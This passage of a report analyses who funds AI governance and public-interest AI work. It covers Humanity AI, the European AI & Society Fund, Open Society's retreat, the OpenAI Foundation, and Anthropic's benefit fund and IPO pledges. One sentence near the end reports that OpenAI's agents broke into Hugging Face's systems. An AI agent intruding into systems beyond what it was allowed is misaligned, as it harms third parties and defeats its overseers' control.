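In the summer of 2021 Julia Reinhardt interviewed staff at four American and ten European foundations for the European AI Fund's *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* The American foundations had typically come to fund AI work through existing programmes on human rights, press freedom and democracy, with a big push around 2017. That year the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, joined the Hewlett Foundation, Luminate and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman in backing a programme on AI ethics at Harvard and MIT. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, several foundations began funding groups that fight racial bias in AI, such as Data for Black Lives.

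MacArthur made its AI grants through Technology in the Public Interest, its smallest programme, at a little over $5 million a year. Much of the money was core funding for new organisations, many of them led by women of colour. MacArthur funded them because it wanted people harmed by technology to take part in debates dominated by computer scientists and lawyers. Several foundations told Reinhardt that they chose broad programme names so they could move money freely between AI and other technology issues.

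Other funders came to AI from different causes. The Ford Foundation had worked on inequality, and the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the maker of the Firefox browser, had campaigned for an open internet. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, gives through several organisations, including the Omidyar Network, Luminate and the AI Collaborative. Open Society, which the financier George Soros founded, funded work on the EU's AI Act and also supported minorities and independent media.

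None of the European foundations Reinhardt interviewed had a programme with "AI" in its name. The Sigrid Rausing Trust in Britain supported digital rights as part of defending protest and free expression. The German Schöpflin Foundation came to the subject through concern about corporate power in politics, and gave some organisations core grants lasting three to ten years. European budgets for this kind of work were typically €1–3 million a year, compared with $3–14 million in the United States. The American sample included Open Philanthropy, so the top of the American range may reflect funding for work on catastrophic risk.

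Reinhardt interviewed 11 European foundations, four of them for the second time, for the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). Reinhardt found that a foundation usually needed one determined insider before it would fund AI work. At one, a programme manager with a computer science background was pressing colleagues to recognise how technology affected the fields they funded. At another, a manager worried about AI spreading extremism among young immigrants but did not expect to convince the leadership, who feared diluting the foundation's work. Funding that depends on one person may end when that person leaves.

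### Humanity AI

On 14 October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI and committed $500 million to it over five years. MacArthur and the Omidyar Network lead the group. The other members are Ford, Mozilla, Packard, Mellon (a large funder of the humanities), Lumina (which funds education), Doris Duke, Kapor and the Siegel Family Endowment. In the Associated Press' *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million* (2025), the Omidyar Network's president, Michele Jawando, cited the influence of technology companies and the Trump administration's rollback of regulation as reasons for the initiative.

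Members must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. These areas are broad; under security, for example, the MacArthur Foundation mentions driverless cars and automated loan decisions.

The foundations can make "aligned" grants themselves, from their ordinary budgets, or pay into a pooled fund. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that manages giving for other donors, runs the fund.

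In May 2026 the members announced the pool's first grants, which they valued at more than $18 million. But $10 million of this was for an open call that had not yet started, so the pool had really awarded $8 million. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each:

- **Research and advocacy on rights, work and accountability:** the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Distributed AI Research Institute, TechEquity, and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice.
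- **Policy discussion:** the Council on Foreign Relations, and the Partnership on AI, which brings technology companies together with researchers and campaigners.
- **Journalism, education and culture:** the Pulitzer Center, Student Defense and Kinfolk Tech.

The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a project to give communities a say in how people build and use AI. The research institute Data & Society leads it, and its first phase consists of public meetings in libraries.

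The equal grants of $500,000 will matter much more to some recipients than to others. One grant could pay for several researchers at a small institute, but would fund only a modest project at the Council on Foreign Relations, a century-old think tank with a large staff.

Humanity AI's open call ran from 10 September to 21 October 2026. It invited American non-profits to propose projects in which workers, students, teachers or artists set the goals, and encouraged applications from groups that had never considered AI part of their work (Humanity AI, 2026). The call covered only education, labour, and the humanities and arts, leaving out democracy and security. A group that fights police use of facial recognition or AI-generated lies about elections would therefore have had to present its work under one of the three covered fields.

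### How much of the $500 million is shared, or new?

The foundations did not say at the launch how they would divide the $500 million between the pool and their own grants. The pool's $8 million in awards and the $10 million open call make up 3.6% of the $500 million. The pool may grow, but most of the money will probably go to grants that each foundation chooses alone.

The MacArthur Foundation, for example, announced $10 million in its first aligned grants to eight organisations, including $2 million each for AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics. If the ten members shared the $500 million equally, each would owe $10 million a year, so these grants would cover MacArthur's first year without it putting any money into the pool.

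AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center received money from both MacArthur and the pool. The pool's grants for work they lead total $4 million, half of what it awarded in May.

It is also unclear how much of the $500 million is additional. MacArthur describes it as "new investments", but the foundation was already spending over $5 million a year on technology in 2021. Five more years at that rate would have come to at least $25 million, half of what MacArthur would give if the funders split the $500 million equally. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the foundation was increasing its grant to the Pulitzer Center as part of Humanity AI. Only the increase is new money for the field, so counting the whole grant would overstate the gain.

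Not all the money will pay for governance. The early grantees that the Associated Press named include a Howard University law school project developing AI tools that advance civil rights, and an association that trains leaders from under-represented groups for careers in science and technology. Neither is mainly trying to change the rules for AI.

### The European AI & Society Fund

The European pool is older and much smaller. It began in 2020 as the European AI Fund, when the EU was preparing its AI Act. According to the King Baudouin Foundation, ten foundations funded its first grants, which totalled €1.55 million and went to 16 organisations. The Network of European Foundations hosts the fund, and every partner has a seat on the steering committee.

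The European AI & Society Fund named 17 partners in early 2026. Nine are European:

- **Germany:** the Robert Bosch Foundation and Stiftung Mercator.
- **The Netherlands:** Adessium, Limelight and Porticus.
- **Elsewhere:** Fondation de France, the King Baudouin Foundation in Belgium, Compagnia di San Paolo in Italy and the Oak Foundation in Switzerland.

The other eight are American or depend on American fortunes: Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Hewlett, the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, Open Society, Luminate and the AI Collaborative. Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla belong to both pools, and Omidyar's money supports both. The Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij joined as the 18th partner, contributing €1 million.

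These partners pledged €10 million in 18 months, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The same page puts the fund's total grants since 2020 at €13.6 million, while the fund's *About Us* page puts them at "over €14.5 million". By either figure, the main European pool has granted less in six years than Coefficient gave Epoch AI in a single grant in October 2026.

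The fund distributed €2.4 million in 2025, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*, down from €3.5 million in 2024. This drop of almost a third is partly due to timing. Two open calls account for the whole 2025 figure, so it seems to leave out €1.8 million that the fund awarded for work in 2026 and 2027.

The larger of the European AI & Society Fund's two calls offered up to €200,000 each for projects that hold governments, employers or companies accountable for harm from AI. The fund chose 15 of 325 proposals, or 4.6%. Applicants asked for €46 million in total, and the fund awarded €2 million. Its smaller call, for work on putting the AI Act into practice, was far less competitive. The fund's *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* reports ten grants from 61 applications, or 16%.

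The fund's low success rate shows that many groups want money, but the 310 projects it turned down were not necessarily all good. *How ready are social and tech justice organisations*, the fund's analysis of the proposals, found that only 44% mentioned any legal framework, although the programme was meant to make new laws work. Most applicants proposed softer measures, such as new ethics guidelines or awareness campaigns, and only 7% wanted to challenge the market power of the big technology companies. The fund still said that it had plenty of strong work to choose from. The success rate was similar at grantmaking.ai, which works in another part of the field and funded about one application in 18.

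The European AI & Society Fund's *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable* lists grants to social justice organisations whose main subject is not technology. They include €108,000 for Friends of the Earth Ireland to campaign on data centres' energy use, and €132,757 for a Spanish group helping informal couriers for the delivery company Glovo claim their employment rights. About three-quarters of the applicants were organisations of this kind.

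Existing grantees also have to compete for funding. The fund assessed 24 of them for renewal and kept 14, according to *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. Split equally over two years, the €1.8 million would give each about €64,000 a year. European Digital Rights, which coordinates much of the campaigning on the AI Act, gets €60,000 a year, which is unlikely to cover more than one policy officer. Eight of the 14 may receive the money without restrictions.

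In *Reclaiming AI for people, society and planet*, the fund says that from 2026 to 2030 it wants to build a stronger community of organisations, bring in more money free of corporate ties, and get funders and campaigners to plan together. It will keep giving flexible grants and add targeted ones, possibly on climate, labour and AI's effects on social life. In August 2026 it opened a €2 million programme called Building Narrative Power, which DevelopmentAid's *Call for proposals* (2026) lists as open to groups across Europe.

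### What grantees reported in 2023

The best evidence on how European groups finance themselves is a voluntary survey that the fund sent to its roughly 30 grantees in February 2023, almost four years ago. The fund promised not to pass the answers to its partner foundations, because grantees feared losing grants if they talked openly about their finances. To save them work, it let them reply in any format, which made the replies hard to compare.

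Two-thirds of the grantees also received money directly from at least one of the fund's partners. They relied heavily on Open Society, the Robert Bosch Foundation and Luminate, especially for core funding. Grantees named 41 philanthropic funders in all, but too few of them would pay for rent and permanent staff.

Grantees most wanted core funding over several years. Some said they could offer staff only short, insecure contracts because project grants did not cover their basic costs. Many expected to shrink or end their AI work if the fund did not renew their grants. Established groups from fields such as health or the environment were financially safer, but would not necessarily keep working on AI. Grantees also struggled to get introductions to foundations that accept applications only by invitation.

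Several of the organisations earned money from consultancy, but only one reported accepting corporate donations. This finding does not describe European civil society as a whole, because the fund chose the organisations itself and values independence from companies. Groups that take corporate money were therefore less likely to be in the sample.

Some of this has changed. The fund had 14 partners in mid-2023 and now has 18, and it supported 60 organisations in 2025, twice as many as in 2023. In the United States, a MacArthur programme manager told Reinhardt in 2023 that hardly any new foundations had entered the field since 2020, but Humanity AI has since made that remark out of date. Open calls give groups without contacts a limited way to get funding.

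The demand for long, flexible grants remains largely unmet. The renewals last two years, six of the 14 recipients are not eligible for unrestricted money, and ten former grantees have lost the fund's support. It is harder to tell whether European groups still depend on the same three foundations, because the fund's later figures count partners and grantees but do not break down each grantee's income.

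### Open Society's withdrawal

Several grantees had warned in the 2023 survey that big foundations were reviewing their strategies, and the fund published this warning in June. On 28 June the board of Open Society adopted a new model, and in July the director of its Berlin office told staff that the model meant ending "large parts of our current work within the European Union". *George Soros foundation's Europe staffers, grantees in disbelief* (Beaty, 2023) reported that Open Society proposed to cut 80% of its staff in Berlin and at least 60% in Brussels.

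According to Telex's *Soros Foundation to be restructured to focus on non-EU countries* (2023), Open Society's Hungarian grantees received a letter in August saying that its money would go to other parts of the world. Open Society was then spending an estimated $1.5 billion a year worldwide. It kept some of its European programmes, including those for Roma communities and for Ukraine, Moldova and the Western Balkans.

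Part of Open Society's reasoning was that the EU already paid for human rights work. But EU money was a poor substitute for groups trying to influence the AI Act. Open Society often gave quick grants with few restrictions, while the EU mostly pays for specific projects. Some of the European fund's grantees had found EU applications too burdensome to attempt. Open Society's staff also supplied legal research and communications advice, and lobbied policymakers themselves.

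Core funding from Open Society, a leading funder of the groups following the AI Act negotiations, became uncertain in the second half of 2023, just as EU institutions were negotiating the final text. Grantees told Beaty that Open Society had not explained the change to them directly, which made it difficult to plan.

The amount of money AI groups lost is unknown. Open Society remained partly involved in the field. It was still a partner of the European AI & Society Fund in early 2026 and contributed to the first €5 million of the fund's fundraising campaign. European Digital Rights and several other well-known groups are still operating, and the AI Act passed with some of the bans they had wanted.

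The lasting damage is probably to core funding. The pooled fund has doubled the number of organisations it supports since 2023, but grants of about €64,000 a year cannot replace the support of a foundation that used to help pay for a whole office. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2025 that Open Society's reorganisation had unsettled the wider human rights field even before the second Trump administration cut foreign aid, and that Open Society did not plan to fill the gap. Digital rights groups therefore face more competition for the remaining donors.

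### How these sums compare with catastrophic-risk funding

| Source | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI, pool and members' own grants | $500m | Five years from October 2025 | Promised |
| Humanity AI, first pooled grants | $8m | May 2026 | Awarded |
| Humanity AI, open call | $10m | Closed October 2026 | Set aside |
| European AI & Society Fund, fundraising | €10m | 18 months | Pledged |
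| European AI & Society Fund, grants | €2.4m | 2025 | Distributed |
| Coefficient Giving, AI | $409m | 2025 | Manifund's total |
| Manifund's 13 catastrophic-risk funders | $1,852m | 2026 | Largely forecasts and targets |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. Manifund's 13 funders gave almost six times that in 2025, and would give more than 18 times that in 2026 if all their forecasts proved correct.

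These ratios overstate the gap between the two fields, because a pool contains only part of its members' giving and many foundations belong to neither pool. Catastrophic-risk funders fairly clearly give more, but how much more is uncertain. If other foundations gave another $100 million a year to rights and public-interest work on AI, which is a guess and perhaps a generous one, catastrophic-risk funders would still have been ahead by almost three to one in 2025, and by about nine to one on the 2026 forecasts.

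The totals also cover different kinds of work. Much of the catastrophic-risk money goes to technical research, which needs expensive engineers and computing, so the gap would be smaller if only spending on policy and campaigning were compared. Humanity AI's total, meanwhile, includes work in education and the arts that has little to do with governance.

Single calls for proposals are easier to compare. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic offered around $10 million, the same amount as Humanity AI's entire open call, for work on one question: how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* promises a first reply within four weeks. Most of its grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, several times what the European fund usually gives.

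The European fund has worried about this imbalance since at least 2023, when it complained that many policymakers took the Future of Life Institute's position as the view of civil society, even though the fund's own grantees worked on fundamental rights and with the people AI affected. The fund described the institute as largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation, although Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift was far larger than Musk's in 2015.

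A fuller count of rights funding would have to start with the foundations' own grant lists, because neither pool's grants include Ford's core support for the Ada Lovelace Institute or the MacArthur Foundation's $300,000 for Civitates, another European pooled fund, to support work on technology and democracy. Some large commitments would still be hard to classify. In February 2025 Ford, MacArthur, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the AI Collaborative were the main philanthropic backers of Current AI, a $400 million initiative meant to widen access to data and computing power for AI that serves the public (Kahn, 2025). A campaign group could not use most of that money to pay its staff.

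## How much comes from AI companies, their foundations and their staff?

AI companies have given fairly little to organisations working on AI governance. Documented gifts total tens of millions of dollars over several years. The shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that a charity owns, or that their holders have promised to give away, are worth hundreds of billions. Hardly any of that wealth has reached the field yet, and nobody knows how much will.

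Money from the AI industry reaches civil society in four ways. A company can give directly or pay into a fund that supports outside researchers. A foundation that owns part of a company, such as the OpenAI Foundation, can make grants. Founders and employees can give away their own shares.

### Gifts and sponsorship from companies

In September 2023 Google's charitable arm, Google.org, announced $20 million for research on how AI affects work, security and government. The recipients included the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the free-market R Street Institute and the education fund of the Leadership Conference, a coalition of American civil rights groups. Google did not say in the announcement how much each organisation would get.

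Other documented gifts are smaller. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an institute on the ethics of AI. In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund to help voters and vulnerable groups deal with deceptive AI content. The fund gave a grant to the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016 and have helped to fund since. Companies also sponsor conferences and support digital policy groups year after year. Google, Microsoft and Meta have long donated to the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of Humanity AI's first grantees.

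Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would give $10,000 and free credits for its product to each of at least 400 non-profits hosting fellows from its "Claude Corps". The cash totals at least $4 million, but it helps non-profits use AI and has little to do with AI governance. Anthropic also set up a $5 million programme for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, which is closer to governance.

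It isn't possible to calculate a reliable total for all these gifts, because American companies don't have to publish what they give directly. Google's American policy team, for example, names the outside organisations it gives the most to, but not the amounts.

### Funds that companies pay into

The best-known company-backed fund is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. They launched the fund that October with more than $10 million for independent research on the safety of advanced models. Some of the money came from philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn and the Packard Foundation, so the companies gave less than the full amount.

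The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum then took over. According to Manifund, the fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025 and announced its latest grantees in December 2025. It had named no new ones by November 2026. It now appears to be winding down, with the remaining money going to narrow research projects.

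This was a small programme for some of the richest companies in the world. BlueDot Impact's quick grants to individuals had reached $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of it paid that year.

Newer company money also goes mostly to technical research:

- Google DeepMind and Google.org joined Schmidt Sciences, a British government research agency and the Cooperative AI Foundation in a call worth up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. It closed in August 2026 and offered grants of up to $1 million.
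- Mercor, which supplies experts to help train AI models, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026. Part of this pays for the time of experts from Mercor's own platform, so some of the support is in kind.

Mercor's fund accepts applicants only in the United States and Britain, and pays their institutions. It admits small startups only if they don't sell AI training data, which rules out Mercor's competitors. A campaign group could apply for little in either programme, or in the British government's Alignment Project, which has several AI companies among its backers.

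### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI and has the power to appoint its board. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put the stake at about $130 billion in October 2026. That figure appears out of date, because it implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, its valuation a year earlier. AI Coachella Valley (2026) put the stake at roughly $220 billion, after a funding round in March 2026 that valued the company at $852 billion.

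The Foundation can't easily spend this wealth, because OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange and it would have to find a buyer for any large sale. By late September 2026 it had committed $815 million and paid out nearly $200 million of that, less than 0.1% of a $220 billion stake. American private foundations must generally spend about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be $11 billion on $220 billion. That rule doesn't cover public charities, and the Foundation has filed its tax returns as one.

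Very little of the money with named recipients is for AI governance. The OpenAI Foundation's three priority programmes are life sciences, "AI resilience", and civil society and philanthropy. The foundation's announcements in September 2026 covered voice technology, public health data and AI forecasts for small farmers.

The largest published grant lists from the OpenAI Foundation's civil society programme are for community services rather than campaigners and think tanks. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 non-profits in 35 American states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000 each. This was the second round of the People-First AI Fund, which prioritised community support services, local arts and culture, and local journalism.

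The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable and to explore an AI companion for people new to jazz. A legal aid group in California is piloting AI tools to help it deal with new clients in several languages. JustFix, in New York, is exploring tools to help renters understand rent records and fight eviction.

The $50 million fund is for groups "exploring how AI can strengthen their work", so it mainly supports AI adoption. Counting it as support for AI governance would badly inflate the figures for the field. However, the grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's products or none. Some of the newsrooms may well investigate AI companies, and the Foundation says it wants communities to shape how people use AI.

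The AI resilience programme, which covers defence against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, is more relevant. In June 2026 the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under it, but Manifund found no published list of them by 1 November. Even if all of this money were for governance, which is very unlikely, it would equal only about a sixth of the $815 million in commitments.

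This may change as the Foundation hires. It has publicly named only three people working on AI resilience, and it has no application route for AI safety work. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose organisation gave rise to METR, joined its board. The Foundation is also developing a separate programme on the economic effects of AI, which could bring in groups concerned with labour.

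### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approved. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company's board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose 50% above a set baseline, but wouldn't have to. For example, if the baseline were a hypothetical $1 trillion and the company reached $1.5 trillion, the board could raise the fund's stake from 5% to 7%, making it worth $105 billion instead of $75 billion.

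The fund would be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic would therefore control the fund, whereas at OpenAI a non-profit controls the company. Anthropic chose an LLC because this structure can combine different kinds of giving, such as large donations to non-profits and direct payments to groups of people. An LLC of this kind doesn't file the public tax return that a charity must, so outsiders would depend on what Anthropic chooses to publish.

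EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported on 26 October that the proposed fund's recipients and governance were still undecided. The only use Anthropic discusses at length is helping workers displaced by AI. It has separately committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market. Anthropic will keep most of its AI safety research in-house, so the new fund might give nothing to outside safety groups.

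Anthropic also says that the fund's shares will not be used for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. Read strictly, this would stop the fund from paying for even the lobbying that American law allows charities to do. It would seem to permit funding for research, public education and evaluations of AI models. It is less clear whether the fund could give core support to a think tank that spends a small part of its budget on lobbying.

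The restriction doesn't apply to Anthropic's other spending. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. On the other side, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. The totals for civil society funding here exclude money for election campaigns because it is separate from charity.

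### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic filed its registration statement, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), eight days after announcing the fund. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on Thursday 19 November 2026, according to a photograph caption in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. (One financial column put the listing on the Wednesday.)

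News reports gave the company a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. This fits the price at which the shares opened, and is well above the price at which Anthropic sold them in its initial public offering (IPO). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives both prices and a total of about 13.4 billion shares, from which the values of the two pledges follow:

| Price per share | Whole company | Benefit fund's 5% | Founders' pledged shares |
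|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00, the offer price | $1.11tn | $56bn | $112bn |
| $111.50, at opening on 19 November | $1.49tn | $75bn | $150bn |
| $88.30, at the close on 20 November | $1.18tn | $59bn | $119bn |

Before the listing, Olson valued the fund's 5% stake at $100 billion, assuming Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion. By the end of the second day of trading, the stake was worth about $59 billion. Any estimate of Anthropic-related giving therefore depends on the share price and date used, as well as the percentage.

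Most of the shares can't be sold yet. Companies usually make insiders agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing during which they may not sell. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages:

- **First day of trading:** up to 315 million shares held by directors and officers other than the founders, and by current and former employees and consultants.
- **15 December and 5 January:** up to 303 million shares on each date.
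- **19 January and 2 February:** up to 353 million shares on each date.
- **Two trading days after the 2026 annual results:** another 1.7 billion shares.

At $88.30 each, the 315 million shares available on the first day were worth about $28 billion, so some employees could already have sold a lot. More shares will be released over the next year, but Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Non-profits that expected large gifts before the end of 2026 will mostly have to wait.

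### Founders and employees

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard valued the pledge at $112 billion at the IPO price. If that was the $83 offer price, the pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, or 10% of the company. The benefit fund would own half that stake.

Employees have made pledges too, and Anthropic encourages this by matching their gifts. Early hires could get a match of three to one, so if one gave shares worth $100,000, the company would add shares worth $300,000. Anthropic says that roughly half of its staff take part in donation matching, though not all at three to one.

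Anthropic makes the match in its own shares, so its other shareholders bear much of the cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the financial figures the company showed prospective investors included a non-cash expense for this giving.

Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which spare them the work of running a foundation. Anthropic works with providers of these funds, such as Daffy. An employee who gives shares to such a fund avoids capital gains tax on them. In California the top combined federal and state rate on long-held shares is about 37%, so an employee who sold $1 million of shares that had cost almost nothing could owe up to $370,000 in tax. If the employee gave the shares instead, the full $1 million would go into the fund.

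These funds have no deadline for paying out, so an employee could make a very large gift in 2027 that doesn't reach a working charity for years. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects younger donors in AI to give quickly. He has a commercial interest in that view, but Anthropic's staff do work in a field where many people think the next few years matter most.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026), the benefit fund and the founders' and employees' pledges together amount to roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. Subtracting 5% for the fund and 10% for the founders leaves about 5% for employees, including any matching shares. That 5% would have been worth about $59 billion on 20 November. The estimate is crude, because an error of one percentage point in the 20% would change it by $12 billion.

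Even so, the pledges are far larger than current funding. Together, the 13 catastrophic-risk funders in Manifund's digest expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. At the price on 20 November, 20% of Anthropic was worth $237 billion, about 128 times as much.

### How likely is $40 billion a year?

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that this figure comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Only Anthropic had done so by late November. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated intended giving at no less than $37 billion a year. That the two estimates are close is weak evidence that either is right, since both depend on what the same few companies are worth and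 on the same donors keeping their promises.

Americans gave about $590 billion to charity in 2024, so another $40 billion a year would be an increase of around 7%. The effect on AI governance could be much larger. If 1% of the new money went to the field, that would be $400 million a year, about what Coefficient gave to AI work in 2025. If 5% did, that would be $2 billion a year, more than all 13 funders together forecast for 2026.

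The share could also be close to zero for many of the donors. People connected to Anthropic care about a wide range of causes, and animal welfare and global poverty groups are also preparing for its money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to supply more of them with mobile phones. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work. The US Treasury secretary said at least one Anthropic co-founder would donate to a government savings scheme for children.

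Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks AI donors may give faster, because many of them see both great danger and great promise in the technology.

Spending the money well would be hard even if the donors wanted to give it quickly. The 13 catastrophic-risk funders have about 140 full-time posts between them. To distribute another $2 billion a year, they would have to hire many more grantmakers or make much larger grants, which would favour existing organisations. Over the next two years, grantmaking capacity seems a more serious limit than the donors' generosity.

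Berger's forecast is best read as a rough estimate of what donors could give if share prices hold. A think tank would be unwise to hire staff based on it.

### What happens if AI shares fall

Suppose a fund holds 5% of a company worth $2 trillion and pays out 5% of its assets each year. The share price then falls by 80%.

| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $2tn | $400bn |
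| Value of the fund's 5% | $100bn | $20bn |
| Annual payout at 5% | $5bn | $1bn |

The fund now gives $4 billion less a year. If it cut all its grants equally, an organisation with a $10 million grant would get $2 million, and would probably have to lay off most of its staff.

The fund could protect its grantees for a time by continuing to pay $5 billion a year, but if the share price didn't recover, it would have to sell a quarter of its original holding each year and would run out after four years. It could instead base each payout on the average value of its assets over three years. Payments would then be about $3.7 billion in the first year after the fall, $2.3 billion in the second and $1 billion in the third, not accounting for the shares sold to make them. This would give organisations time to find other donors.

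Selling shares early works better. If the fund had sold half its shares before the fall and kept the proceeds in cash, it would have $60 billion afterwards and could pay out $3 billion. But founders and employees can't sell shares that are under lock-up, and a rush to sell when the lock-up ends could push the price down, a danger MarketWatch describes.

A fall of this size is possible. Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, though they later recovered. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, depended heavily on Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and in 2022 it cut its planned support for GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million. More recently, Pau reported in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras had fallen sharply within six months of its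 listing.

Anthropic's price fell 21% from its opening on 19 November to the close the next day. The 5% meant for the benefit fund lost more than $15 billion on paper, about eight times what Manifund's 13 funders expected to give in 2026.

The established funders also have money tied to AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson said that he and Cari Tuna had moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. Unless the non-profit has sold the stake, its wealth still depends on Anthropic's share price. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A crash in AI shares could therefore reduce the resources of the field's two best-known donors and of Anthropic's founders and staff at the same time.

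Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the companies that build it. Her example is Redwood Research, the safety group that OpenAI called in after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Coefficient funds Redwood, and much of the new money Coefficient expects depends on the IPOs. Her argument overstates the problem at present, because Coefficient's existing wealth doesn't come only from AI companies. It would become more accurate if gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff grew to at least match Coefficient's.

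Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having many donors helps if one of them loses interest or, like Sam Bankman-Fried, turns out to be a fraud, but it helps much less if Anthropic's share price falls while most of them still hold its shares.

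## How far can organisations live on small donations, memberships and paid work?

An organisation with thousands of small donors can survive the loss of any one of them, and a fall in Anthropic's share price would barely affect it. A few digital rights groups raise much of their income from small donors, but research institutes and think tanks raise very little this way. Few organisations of either kind earn much from services.

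### Where six organisations get their income

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) campaigns and brings lawsuits over privacy and free speech in the United States. In Vienna, noyb brings legal complaints under EU data protection law, including two against OpenAI, and epicenter.works campaigns on surveillance and digital rights. Bits of Freedom does similar work in the Netherlands. In Berlin, AlgorithmWatch investigates automated decision-making, and the think tank interface works on technology policy.

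The figures below come from EFF's 2024 annual report, noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), epicenter.works' *2025 Transparency Report*, Bits of Freedom's *Supporters & finances*, AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026) and interface's *Financial Transparency*.

| Organisation | Year | Income | Individuals | Foundations and other grants | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noyb (Austria) | 2025 | €1.56m | 75% | 21% | 1% at most |
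| EFF (US) | To June 2024 | $33.2m | 58% | 6% | None |
| epicenter.works (Austria) | 2025 | €0.83m | 45% | 51% | 4% |
| Bits of Freedom (Netherlands) | 2025, provisional | €1.82m | 26% | 67% | None listed |
| interface (Germany) | 2024 | €1.86m | Under 3% | 91% | 5% |
| AlgorithmWatch (Germany) | 2025 | €2.01m | 2% | 96% | 0.1% |

The categories don't match exactly. For noyb and epicenter.works, the individuals column includes some gifts from businesses, and for noyb and interface, the grants column includes government money. Most of EFF's remaining income came from court awards and investments.

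The 58% of EFF's income that came from individuals also overstates how much it depends on small donors. Of the $19.2 million it received from individuals, $11.7 million was legacies. Gifts under $1,000 came to $4.0 million, or 12% of its total income.

noyb's long-term aim is to get 66% of its funding from individual supporting members and less than 10% of its budget from any other funder. In 2025, membership fees made up at most 42% of its income, and one-off donations brought the total to 75%. epicenter.works, also based in Vienna, has 2,127 supporting members but got 32% of its income from one funder, Global Impact Ventures.

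The Internet Freedom Foundation in India also chose to fund itself mainly through small donations. It relied on Indian donors, and so avoided the country's restrictions on foreign funding. More than 3,000 people had donated by 2022, according to Ars Electronica's *Internet Freedom Foundation*. Companies had donated too, including the social media company ShareChat, whose industry the foundation campaigns on.

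### What members cost and how steadily they pay

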